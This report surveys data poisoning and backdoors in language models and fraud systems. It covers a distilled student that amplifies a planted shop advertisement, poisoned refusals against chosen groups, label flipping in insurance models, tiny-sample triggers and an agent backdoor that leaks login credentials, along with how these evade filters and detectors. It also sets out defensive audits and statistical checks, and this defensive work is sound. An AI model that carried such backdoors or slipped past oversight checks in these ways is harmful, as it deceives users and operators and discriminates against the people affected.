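In distillation, a large model (the teacher) answers thousands of prompts, and a developer trains a small model (the student) to give the same answers. The student costs much less to run and can perform well on a narrow task, which suits a shop that wants an assistant only for product questions. Google and OpenAI both offer services for distilling their models.

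Because a student learns to treat its teacher's answers as correct, direct imitation also passes on the teacher's systematic errors (*Residual-as-Teacher*, 2026). *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student can amplify a bias that remains in its teacher after developers have tried to remove it. That study involved no attacker, so a student being more biased than its teacher is not by itself a sign of tampering.

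A shop that distils a vendor's model cannot see the data that model was trained on. Vendors often buy fine-tuning data from suppliers, who may employ thousands of remote contractors. Chaudhari and colleagues assume the attacker controls a few dishonest contractors and nothing else.

### How often the models promoted Gibble

The researchers fine-tuned the teacher, Gemma2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, on 10,000 examples. They trained the student, Gemma2-2B, on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts covering ten tasks. In one version of the experiment, the attacker supplied 50 of the teacher's training examples (0.5%) to make the model promote Gibble in as many tasks as possible. In the other, the attacker supplied 25 (0.25%) to make it promote Gibble only in summaries of product reviews. The researchers then measured the share of 500 test answers that promoted Gibble.

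| Poisoned examples | Test task | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Tasks used to train the student | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 | Tasks that neither model saw in fine-tuning | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| 25 | Summaries of product reviews | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models trained without the poisoned examples never promoted Gibble.

The student's lead on the tasks it was trained for is uncertain because it is smaller than the variation between runs, but it recurred in all three other model pairs tested. The increase on unseen tasks is much larger. In one pair, the promotion rate rose from 1.6% in the teacher to 46.8% in the student. A shop that vetted that teacher with 50 unrelated prompts would have had a 45% chance (0.984⁵⁰) of seeing no promotion.

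When the attacker targeted one task, the promotion did not spread even to similar tasks, such as summaries of film reviews. Scores on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, stayed about the same in both versions, so a shop that relies on benchmark results to approve new models would have missed the tampering. But the experiment was small. A vendor's fine-tuning data may be far larger and more varied, and planting advertising in 0.25% of it may not have the same effect.

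### Why detectors passed the advertisements

Chaudhari and colleagues ran three kinds of detector on the poisoned examples, as a vendor might when screening a supplier's data, but not on the student model's answers to users.

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity is exp(−average log-probability per token), so a value of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. The filter flags high values, which often indicate garbled or unnatural text. The poisoned answers averaged 7.8 and the honest ones 14.1, so the filter would have flagged honest answers first. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the attack evades the filter, because the model that measured the perplexity had also written the promotions, but any fluent advertisement would probably pass.

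The researchers also tried three bias classifiers. A toxicity classifier, which looks for hateful or offensive language, gave 0% for both poisoned and clean answers. HONEST, which checks for hurtful words, gave 0.008 for the poisoned answers and 0.006 for the clean ones. Regard, which measures whether text portrays demographic groups positively or negatively, rated 61.4% of the clean answers as negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones. A vendor with trusted answers to the same prompts might have noticed the change in tone, but a classifier used to catch negative language would have flagged the advertisements less often than the clean answers.

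Finally, an LLM judge, Qwen2-32B, rated each example for bias from 1 to 10. The judge was prompted to look for bias in general, because a defender would not know which bias to expect. The poisoned examples received low scores, with a distribution similar to that of clean examples from five other tasks.

One of the student's answers helps explain these results. A customer had complained that a glass product was so thin that it broke and cut their feet. The model summarised the complaint correctly, then suggested looking for alternatives on Gibble Shopping. The answer is polite, fluent and relevant, and an honest model might occasionally name a real shop in the same way. The same company appears in three-quarters of such summaries, which is abnormal, but a reader cannot see this from any single summary.

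Detectors built for advertising do better. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on thousands of chatbot answers, some with advertisements that LLMs had inserted. The best classifier marked the exact words in an advertisement. It found at least 98.8% of the advertisements in every test, including subtle ones by newer LLMs, and raised about ten false alarms on 4,316 answers without advertisements. A smaller classifier found 93.8% of advertisements like those in its training data but only 62.7% of the subtlest ones. All the advertisements were synthetic, and none came from a model with poisoned training data.

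A shop could also write a rule for each task. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest, for example, that a summary of a product review should never propose another product. This rule would have caught the Gibble answer, but it cannot work for the shop's main assistant, whose job is to propose products. A trained classifier may also have trouble with that assistant's answers, because an honest recommendation can read much like an advertisement.

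### Counting mentions over many answers

Shoppers rarely notice promotion within one conversation, but it can be obvious when many shoppers' choices are added up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. In one group, an LLM promoted the sponsored books and was instructed to hide the promotion. Only 14.6% of this group reported any bias, but 40.7% chose a sponsored book, which is more than eight standard errors above the 20% expected by chance.

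For Gibble the same kind of count is easy. Clean models mentioned the company in none of 500 answers, whereas the student promoted it in about 167 of 500 on unseen tasks. A real brand is harder because honest answers mention it too. Suppose the shop sends 2,000 stored requests to its old model and to a newly distilled one. The old model names a certain kettle brand in 100 answers and the new one in 150. If the two models did not differ, the gap would have a standard error of

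√(0.0625 × 0.9375 × 2/2,000) ≈ 0.0077,

or 0.77 percentage points. The actual rise is 2.5 points, a little over three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation assumes that the shop chose which brand to test before looking at the results. Chaudhari and colleagues say the defender's central difficulty is not knowing which bias the attacker planted. If the shop instead tests all 400 brands it sells at the 5% level, it should expect about 20 false alarms. A common correction divides the 5% by 400, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3.84. The test can still detect a planted bias, but it is less sensitive. The kettle brand's 150 mentions are no longer enough to flag it, though 160 would be, compared with 129 if the shop had suspected this brand from the start.

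Gibble would not be on a list of brands that the shop sells, so to catch it the shop would have to extract every company and product name from both sets of answers, which might yield 10,000 names. One of these names might be absent from the old answers and appear in 19 of the new ones. If the change of model made no difference, each of those 19 answers would be equally likely to come from either model. The chance that all 19 come from the same model is 2 × (1/2)¹⁹, or about one in 260,000, which is still significant after correcting for 10,000 comparisons. So a new name in just under 1% of answers is enough to justify an inquiry. The explanation may be innocent, for example if the company launched its product after the old model's training ended.

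The shop also has to count mentions separately for each task, because promotion that appears only in summaries of product reviews could be too rare to notice in the total. The shop would find none of these mentions if its test set had no such summaries.

Some planted biases can't be detected by counting how often a name appears. In another of the Gibble team's experiments, the student suggested a meat dish in 72.4% of its summaries of recipe reviews, even for vegetarian recipes. The researchers measured this by asking another LLM whether each summary suggested meat, but an operator would first have to think of that question. Screening the training data can also miss a planted bias. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that comparing word frequencies with a reference set stopped overt poisoning but not a covert kind. Audits of the trained model sometimes caught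 the covert kind.

The choice of baseline can also hide the problem. If the shop distilled its old model from the same poisoned teacher, both models will promote Gibble and the comparison will show little change. Comparing the student with its teacher has the same weakness. A model from an unrelated vendor is a more independent baseline, but its recommendations will also differ for reasons other than tampering, so the shop should treat a gap as a reason to investigate.

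### Refusals aimed at one group

Poisoned training data can also make a model withhold answers. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) extended this behaviour to harmless questions about a chosen topic or from a chosen group. The paper claims that controlling 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, the lowest share it tested, is enough to cause bias, but the refusal rates it quotes start at 0.2%. At 0.2%, a version of Llama 3.1 refused 76% of questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. Broader targets took more data. At 2%, a version of Llama 2 refused an average of 68% of questions across four targets: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

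The effect carried over into applications. The researchers built a medical chatbot on a model with 1% poisoned data, and it refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but hardly any of the same questions from other patients. A CV-screening system with the same share of poisoned data rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University, but 2% when the researchers changed only the university's name.

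Ordinary quality checks would miss this because the poisoned models kept normal scores for helpfulness and safety and refused only about 2% of questions on other topics. A filter that checks answers for harmful content would not flag a polite apology. PEFTGuard, a program that inspects added weights for signs of poisoning, classified all ten poisoned models it received as clean. A detector based on the model's internal activity was at least 98% accurate on conventional backdoors, which need a trigger, but only 5% to 13% accurate on these refusals. Further fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the behaviour without removing it. After 150 training passes through a set of questions about cricket, a poisoned model still refused 19% to 27% of questions, depending on the target.

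Comparing refusal rates by group would reveal it quickly. Al Mamun and colleagues use the demographic parity difference, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. In the CV test, 98% of candidates passed when their CVs named another university and 73% when they named Stanford, a difference of 25 percentage points (the paper gives about 27). With 100 CVs in each set, that difference is about five standard errors.

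To make such a count, a lender has to log the model's refusals to assess an application separately from its recommendations to refuse a loan. Careless serving software could record a reply like "I'm sorry, I can't help with this application" as a recommendation to refuse. Suppose a lender logs these replies correctly, and its model normally gives them for 1% of applications in every group. Someone then poisons the model against a group that sends 500 of the 10,000 applications each month, and the model declines to assess 23% of that group's applications. That makes 115 unanswered applications from this group and 95 from everyone else. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 2.1%, which might look like the result of a vendor's more cautious safety settings. Comparing the groups would reveal the gap between 23% and 1%.

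Smaller gaps are common in models with no known tampering. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary models refuse harmful requests about some groups more readily than about others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found similar gaps for harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. On a set of harmless prompts that sounded risky, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% across the models, so a lender that changes models could see a large jump in refusals without an attacker being involved.

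Groups' refusal rates can also differ because the groups send different mixes of requests. Suppose the lender's model refuses 1% of routine applications and 20% of those that mention a past fraud, regardless of group. If 10% of one group's applications and 30% of another's mention a past fraud, the groups' overall refusal rates will be 2.9% and 6.7%. To remove this effect, Al Hasan and Biswas calculate each group's refusal rate separately for each type of request, then weight those rates by the same overall mix for every group. In this example, the adjusted rates are equal. Paired tests, which change only the group, avoid the problem.

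The lender may not know which group to examine, and routine fairness tests would probably not cover lawyers or the graduates of one university. It can start from the unanswered applications instead, because they are few and easy to recognise. In the example above, 55% of the 210 unanswered applications come from a group that sends 5% of all applications. Sorting them by occupation, university, postcode and broker would soon reveal the pattern, if the application form records the attribute the attacker chose.

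## Flipped labels and hidden triggers in fraud detection

Poisoned training data can harm fraud detection in two ways. Wrong labels worsen the model's general performance, so it misses more fraud. A backdoor leaves normal performance intact and changes the model's output only when its trigger appears, which may be in one case in many thousands.

### A recall of 47%

A fraud model's recall is the share of actual frauds that it flags. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels (marking frauds as honest or honest claims as fraud) cut recall from 88% to 47%. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, obtained these figures with a million records and a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote on each case. Random forests are standard in fraud detection but much simpler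 than LLMs, so the experiment does not show how an LLM fine-tuned on the same labels would perform.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide to such damage because fraud is rare. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. In the experiment, the share of honest claims that the model flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%. At those rates, the insurer would see these results:

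| | Clean labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 880 | 470 |
| Frauds missed | 120 | 530 |
| Honest claims flagged | 495 | 2,772 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.4% | 96.7% |

The insurer misses more than four times as many frauds, but accuracy falls by only 2.7 percentage points, and most of that drop comes from extra false alarms. If the false alarms had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen by 0.4 points to 99.0%, the same score as a model that never flags anything.

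Kure and colleagues report a much larger fall in accuracy, from 97.2% to 74.5%, which the survey leaves out. This doesn't fit their other figures, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. With a recall of 47% and 2.8% of honest claims flagged, an accuracy of 74.5% would require about 45% of all claims to be fraudulent. But the paper also gives a precision of 38%, meaning that 38% of flagged claims were fraudulent, which implies a fraud share of about 3.5% and an accuracy of about 95%.

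The paper also doesn't make clear how many labels changed. One passage describes flipping 5% of the fraud labels, while another describes flipping 5% of both the fraud and honest labels. For the insurer's 100,000 claims, flipping only fraud labels would mark 50 fraudulent claims as honest. Flipping both kinds would also mark 4,950 honest claims as fraud, so 84% of the claims marked as fraud would be honest. The paper mentions a significant change in the balance between the classes, which fits flipping both kinds better.

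The test labels may also have been wrong, because the paper's workflow lists the poisoning before the split into training and test data. Of the 5,900 claims marked as fraud in the second version, only 950 are actually fraudulent. A perfect detector would flag only those 950, so its measured recall would be 16%. Some of the reported fall may therefore come from errors in the test labels. The experiment supports the view that random label errors can badly damage the detection of a rare class, but an insurer shouldn't rely on the size of the effect.

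### Which errors increase, and where

Slice analysis means calculating recall and the false alarm rate for each slice of the cases, as well as overall. Suppose the insurer's claims come through 400 garages, and someone marked one garage's past frauds as honest before the insurer retrained its model. In the following month, investigators confirm 100 frauds, including five from that garage, and the model flagged none of the five. Overall recall falls from 88% to about 84%, a drop of less than one and a half standard errors. But the probability that a model with 88% recall would miss all five is only 0.12⁵, or about one in 40,000. Even if all 400 garages had five confirmed frauds each, the chance of seeing this result at one or more of them would be about 1%.

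This calculation treats the frauds as independent. If one gang filed all five claims using a new method, a clean model could miss them all as well.

The direction of the errors is another clue. Someone who wants fraudulent claims paid needs the model to miss frauds and has no use for extra false alarms. Random flipping increased both in the insurance experiment. Other causes would typically produce other combinations:

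| Cause | Missed frauds | Honest claims flagged | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly flipped labels | More | More | Everywhere |
| A higher alert threshold | More | Fewer | Everywhere |
| A new method of fraud | More | About the same | Wherever fraudsters use it |
| Labels flipped to protect one garage | More | Fewer | At that garage |

An accident can also produce the last pattern, for example if a faulty import lost one garage's fraud markers. The insurer would need the labels' edit history to tell an accident from sabotage.

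All these measurements require correct labels. Firms often set aside part of their archive for testing, and if an insider edited the archive before the split, both parts are poisoned. Say the insider marked 50 of the garage's frauds as honest, and the insurer reserved a fifth of the archive for testing. About ten of the false labels end up in the test data. The poisoned model passes those claims and is marked correct, while a clean model flags them and is marked wrong, so the poisoned model scores better on these claims. The insurer should instead take the labels for its reference set from a separate source, such as the investigators' original case files.

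Repeated retraining can hide damage in another way. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on synthetic data in which an attacker added a few bad examples before each round of training. The error rate was 0% after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% by the fifteenth. An operator who compared each version only with the previous one would probably have dismissed the early increases as noise. Also comparing each version with a fixed older model would make the accumulated change easier to see.

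### About 250 documents

Planting a backdoor may take very little data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

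At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the trigger, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. A hundred documents were too few. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the rise exceeded 200 in models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Without the trigger, these models wrote coherently.

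During fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor's success. The model still usually refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly different, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service gave a similar result.

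Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not test complex behaviours or models above 13 billion weights. Gibberish is simple and conspicuous, but a useful backdoor in a fraud model would have to produce an ordinary-looking "no further action" on the right case, which may take more examples to teach.

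A later study, *SilentCall* (2026), partly fills this gap. It fine-tuned openly released models that act as agents, meaning they can operate other software. The backdoor made the agents run an extra, hidden command that sent out login credentials, while the user received the same answer as before. Success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. When these outnumbered the clean ones, the agent ran the hidden command even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

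A small percentage of suspicious records therefore doesn't mean an operator's data is safe. But a fixed number of poisoned records is far easier to find in a small data set than in a large one. Suppose 250 of the 100,000 claims used for fine-tuning are poisoned. A random check of 1,000 claims would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The 13-billion-weight model's training text contained 260 billion tokens. If its ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about one in 600,000 was poisoned, and a random check of 1,000 would have less than a 0.2% chance of including one. In both cases, the checker would also have to recognise the poisoned record, and a fraudulent claim labelled as honest looks like any other honest claim until someone investigates it.

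### An LLM that dismissed one user's alerts

The closest published match to LLM fraud triage comes from computer security. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) studies LLMs that read alerts about suspicious programs on employees' computers and label each one benign or malicious. The researchers took 850 benign and 150 malicious synthetic alerts, set aside a tenth for testing, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on the rest. For the poisoned versions, they added about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, labeled "benign", to the training data. They then tested the clean and poisoned versions on other malicious alerts from Alice.

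| Version | Accuracy: Llama | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed: Llama | Accuracy: Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned models look like a large improvement over the originals. A security team that chose a model by its overall score, and had no clean fine-tuned version to compare it with, might well adopt a poisoned one. Anyone using Alice's account could then run malicious programs without the LLM escalating an alert.

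However, the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. With this mix of alerts, a model that called everything benign would score about 85%, and one that called everything malicious would score about 15%. The original models scored close to 15%, so they probably flagged almost everything. The poisoned models scored slightly below 85%, so they may have dismissed most malicious alerts from every user. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate figure for other users' malicious alerts, so their results do not establish that the blind spot was limited to Alice. Poisoning clearly affected Llama, whose dismissals rose from 20% to 100%. The effect is less clear for Qwen, because the clean version already dismissed 71%.

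It is also unclear whether the test that produced the 82.7% figure included some of Alice's mislabelled alerts. If it did, the models were scored as correct for dismissing them, just as the insurer's poisoned model was for approving the garage's fraudulent claims.

A paired test would settle the question about Alice. The team could take alerts it knows are malicious, change only the user's name, and compare the answers. A bank could do the same with its merchants because it has a complete list of them. Testing 30 known frauds with 2,000 merchant names would take 60,000 requests, which a small model on the bank's own servers could process without much trouble. But if the trigger were a combination, such as Alice's name together with a codeword, changing the name alone would reveal nothing.

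### How many cases someone would have to read

If the trigger is an odd phrase in free text, such as the description of a payment, there is no list to work through. An operator might instead review cases at random. If a share q of requests contains the trigger, a random review of n requests includes at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For a trigger in one of every 100,000 requests, a review of 5,000 gives 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. To have a 95% chance, the operator needs

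n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000.

The number of decisions to review is roughly 3 divided by q, or 300,000 here. The lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, so it would have to review every one for two and a half years. If the reviewer recognised a triggered case only half the time, the number would double to 600,000.

An attacker who uses a trigger so rarely has to gain a lot from each use, usually by requesting a large sum. Suppose that all the triggered cases are among the largest 2% of requests. The trigger then occurs in one of every 2,000 requests in that group, and reviewing 6,000 of them gives a 95% chance of including at least one triggered case. The lender would still have to wait for 300,000 requests to arrive, but it would review only 2% of them. If the attacker prefers many small sums, the trigger appears more often. With 20 uses in 10,000 decisions, a random review of 1,500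 gives the same 95% chance.

The formula assumes the trigger appears at a steady rate. In *SilentCall*, the trigger was a date in 2026 in the agent's system prompt. Reviewing requests from 2025, however many, would have found nothing, and from 1 January 2026 every request would have set off the hidden command. An operator can check for this kind of trigger by replaying stored cases with different dates and comparing the agent's actions as well as its answers.

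### Checking the training data

An operator who fine-tunes a model can look for poison before training. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, propose a method for someone who already has a clean data set and wants to know whether a new version contains poison. They call it the Conformal Separability Test:

1. Train one model on the known clean data and another on the new data.
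2. For the case in question, calculate a p-value for every possible label under each model. This is roughly the share of comparison cases that fit their own labels no better than this case fits this label.
3. For each label, take the smaller of the two p-values. Then take the largest of these results.
4. Flag the case if the final number is below a threshold such as 0.05, because no label is then plausible under both models.

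Suppose the clean model gives a claim p-values of 0.60 for "fraud" and 0.03 for "honest", and the new model gives 0.02 and 0.70. The smaller p-value for each label is 0.02 for "fraud" and 0.03 for "honest". The larger of these is 0.03, so the test flags the claim. The paper proves that any attack that meets the paper's definition of effective must produce such disagreements.

The experiments used only images. The researchers added a patch to 0.1% of the training images in a set of small photographs and changed the labels of the patched images. The model's accuracy on clean images did not fall (93.4% without the poison, 94.1% with it), but the patch produced the attacker's label 99.8% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05, the test missed 2.4% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. If the same rates applied to 100,000 claims with 250 poisoned ones, the insurer would have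 about 1,040 claims to investigate, roughly a quarter of them poisoned.

Results for text may be much worse. Esfandiari and colleagues also do not know how much clean data the test needs. Fraud poses a further problem because it changes over time. If criminals adopt a new method, a model trained on recent claims may classify the resulting claims as fraudulent while the clean model, trained on older claims, classifies them as honest. The test would flag this concept shift as poisoning.

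*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) does not need a clean data set, only the labelled training data and a guess at the label the attacker wants, which in fraud detection is usually "honest". It first trains a small temporary model. For each training example with the guessed label, it removes one word at a time and measures how much the model's score for that label drops. A trigger word should cause a large drop wherever it appears. SCOUT averages the drops for each word and deletes the examples that contain the words with the highest averages. The operator then trains the real model on the rest.

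In a test on news articles, a trigger made of rare words worked every time in an undefended model but only 2.9% of the time after SCOUT was applied. SCOUT was much weaker against triggers that do not depend on particular words. A Biblical writing style still worked as a trigger in 42% to 67% of cases. The researchers also poisoned seven small medical chatbots so that questions about eyesight led to recommendations of a particular provider. These attacks succeeded 31% to 100% of the time before SCOUT and 0% to 52% of the time after it.

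The largest of these models had a billion weights, and the attacker controlled 5% to 10% of the training data. The insurer's 250 poisoned claims are only 0.25% of its 100,000, so their trigger might be too rare to stand out. Some words will score highest even in a clean data set, and SCOUT will select them. In an insurer's archive, these could be legitimate signs of an honest claim, and deleting the examples that contain them could make the model worse.

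### Scanning the weights

A lender that downloads an openly released model usually gets the weights but not the training data. Researchers have recently developed scanners for this situation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one from Microsoft, *Trigger in the Haystack*, which gets the model to reproduce memorised training examples. The scanner then looks for recurring strings and tests which of them change the model's behaviour.

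The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and the developers offer no formal guarantee.

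Another method uses a model's weights to look for backdoors without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights ranked a word or word fragment from the trigger first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, were small and old by current standards. Someone who knew about the test could also defeat it. The method found neither trigger in two backdoors trained to evade it, and both backdoors still worked every time.

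Larger comparisons should show how well such results generalize. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 models with known backdoors, from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for testing whether a method can recover the trigger. Some of its backdoors change the model's attitude to a particular subject, which is closer to biased triage than producing gibberish is.

An operator who runs the model can also monitor its internal activity with a probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, that a model was about to carry out its planted behaviour. The researchers had built the backdoors themselves, but some of the probes worked without information about the trigger. A lender could in principle run such a probe on every application rather than only a sample.

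### When the operator sees only the answers

A lender that rents its model through an interface can use none of these methods on the vendor's training data or weights. But after discovering a fraud that the model missed, it can rerun the case, leaving out a different phrase each time. If the model flags the case only when one harmless-looking phrase is missing, that phrase may be a trigger. The lender can then add the phrase to other known frauds to see whether the model passes those too, and search past decisions for it.

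To find a backdoor before the loss becomes known, the lender could run a second model from an unrelated vendor on every application and have staff review the disagreements. Suppose the two models disagree on 300 of the 10,000 applications each month, and one fraudulent application contains the trigger. If the second model flags 88% of such frauds, the triggered application has an 88% chance of being among the 300, compared with 3% if staff reviewed 300 applications at random. The lender should not fine-tune both models on the same archive, because poisoned examples could give them the same backdoor.

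## A customer-churn model and two causes of the same shift

Someone can also mislead a model without changing it, by altering the records it receives. Such tampering is hard to recognise because records also change when customers change or software breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that even these two non-malicious causes can look alike.

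The main example is a music-streaming service whose model predicts churn, or which subscribers won't renew. People who listen less are more likely to leave, so the model relies heavily on recorded activity. One week, recorded activity falls. Customers may be using the service less, or the software may have failed to match them with their listening events in another database table, a step called a join. When the software finds no match, it fills in a zero.

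### Why the fall does not identify its cause

The argument has four steps:

1. The model receives recorded features X*, such as the activity count in the database. It never receives the true features X, such as how much the customer really listened.
2. The mix of records depends on how customers behave, P(X), and on how the software turns behaviour into records, P(X*|X). In symbols, P(X*) = Σ P(X*|X) P(X), where the sum runs over all values of X. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.
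3. A change in either factor can produce the same P(X*).
4. An operator who knows only that P(X*) has changed therefore can't tell which factor changed.

A hypothetical service with 10,000 customers illustrates the third step. The service records only whether each customer was active last month. 40% of inactive customers leave, compared with 5% of active ones. The model predicts that everyone recorded as inactive will leave. In the table, the failed join affects a random quarter of customers when it is the only change, and a random seventh when customer behaviour also changes.

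| | Before | Customers less active | Join fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly inactive | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Recorded as inactive | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Customers who leave | 1,200 | 1,900 | 1,200 | 1,550 |
| Leavers the model flags | 800 | 1,600 | 900 | 1,250 |
| F1 score | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of correctly flagged leavers, divided by the number of flagged customers plus the number of leavers. A dashboard of recorded activity would show 4,000 inactive customers in all three scenarios, even though the model has become slightly better in one and much worse in another. The causes also need different responses, because new behaviour may call for retraining, which would not fix a broken join.

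The same difficulty can arise when every record is correct. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an operator who knows everything about the old cases and their answers, and everything about the new inputs. They prove that this operator can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X) for those cases. In one of their examples, the new inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift, and the two explanations imply different error rates for every classifier.

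In a lending version of that example, suppose 10% of applicants default, and half of the defaulters but a sixth of the others have a short credit history. Applicants with short histories then make up 20% of the total. If that share rises to 22% because of covariate shift, the lender should expect 10.4% of applicants to default. If the rise is due to label shift, the lender should expect 16%. Mougan Navarro (2025) concludes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that operators can detect changed inputs without knowing the correct answers, but cannot estimate the loss of accuracy without further assumptions.

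### Two methods that assume opposite causes

Importance weighting estimates current performance from old, labelled cases. Each case's weight is the current share of such cases divided by their earlier share. At the invented service, the share of customers recorded as inactive has risen from 20% to 40%, so each old inactive case gets a weight of 2 and each old active case gets 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The weighted F1 score is 0.54.

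This is correct if customers really are less active. The method assumes that customers with the same record still leave at the same rate, but a failed join breaks that assumption. Half of the customers now recorded as inactive are still listening, so the group leaves at a rate of 22.5% instead of 40%, and the true F1 score is 0.35.

Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption. It pairs new records with old ones to minimise the total difference within pairs, then gives each new record the label of the old record it was paired with. At the invented service, it would pair 2,000 of the new inactive records with the 2,000 old inactive ones. It would have to pair the other 2,000 with old active customers, only 5% of whom left. The estimated F1 score is 0.35, which is correct if the failed join caused the shift but wrong if the change in behaviour did.

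Decker, Thon and colleagues developed this estimate in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) for problems such as speckles on a camera lens, which alter a picture but not the object in it. They prove that if the shift changes the probabilities of the labels by at most ε for any case, the estimated average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is wrong by at most 2ε. For a dirty lens, ε is close to zero. But a customer who stops listening becomes 35 percentage points more likely to leave, so ε is 0.35 and the limit is 0.70, which gives hardly any assurance.

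Leest and colleagues tested both methods on real data from a streaming service. They simulated a change in behaviour by including more low-activity customers, and simulated a failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of the customers. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 repetitions.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
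|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did better than assuming no change only when its assumption about the cause was correct. When both changes happened, an operator would have done best to keep the old score. The two changes may have pushed the F1 score in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, as they do at the invented service.

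### Logging the faults and reproducing them

More analysis of the same records can't remove the ambiguity, so Leest and colleagues collect information about the pipeline, the software that produces the records. In the invented scenario with both changes, a log of each join would show that one in seven had failed. Among the customers whose join succeeded, 30% would be inactive, up from 20%. The operator could then test the model on old cases with known outcomes:

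1. Weight the old cases so that 30% of the customers are inactive.
2. Set activity to zero for a random seventh of them, as the failed join did.
3. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

The result is the correct F1 score, 0.45. The calculation works because the join failed for customers at random. If it had failed mostly for new customers, the customers whose join succeeded would not represent all customers.

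The researchers describe six faults that an operator can reproduce in this way:

| Fault | What to log | How to reproduce it on old cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Whether each value was missing | Blank the field at the same rate and fill it as the live software does |
| Failed join | Whether each match succeeded | Blank all the fields that come from that table |
| Stale snapshot | The age of the stored data | Substitute older stored values |
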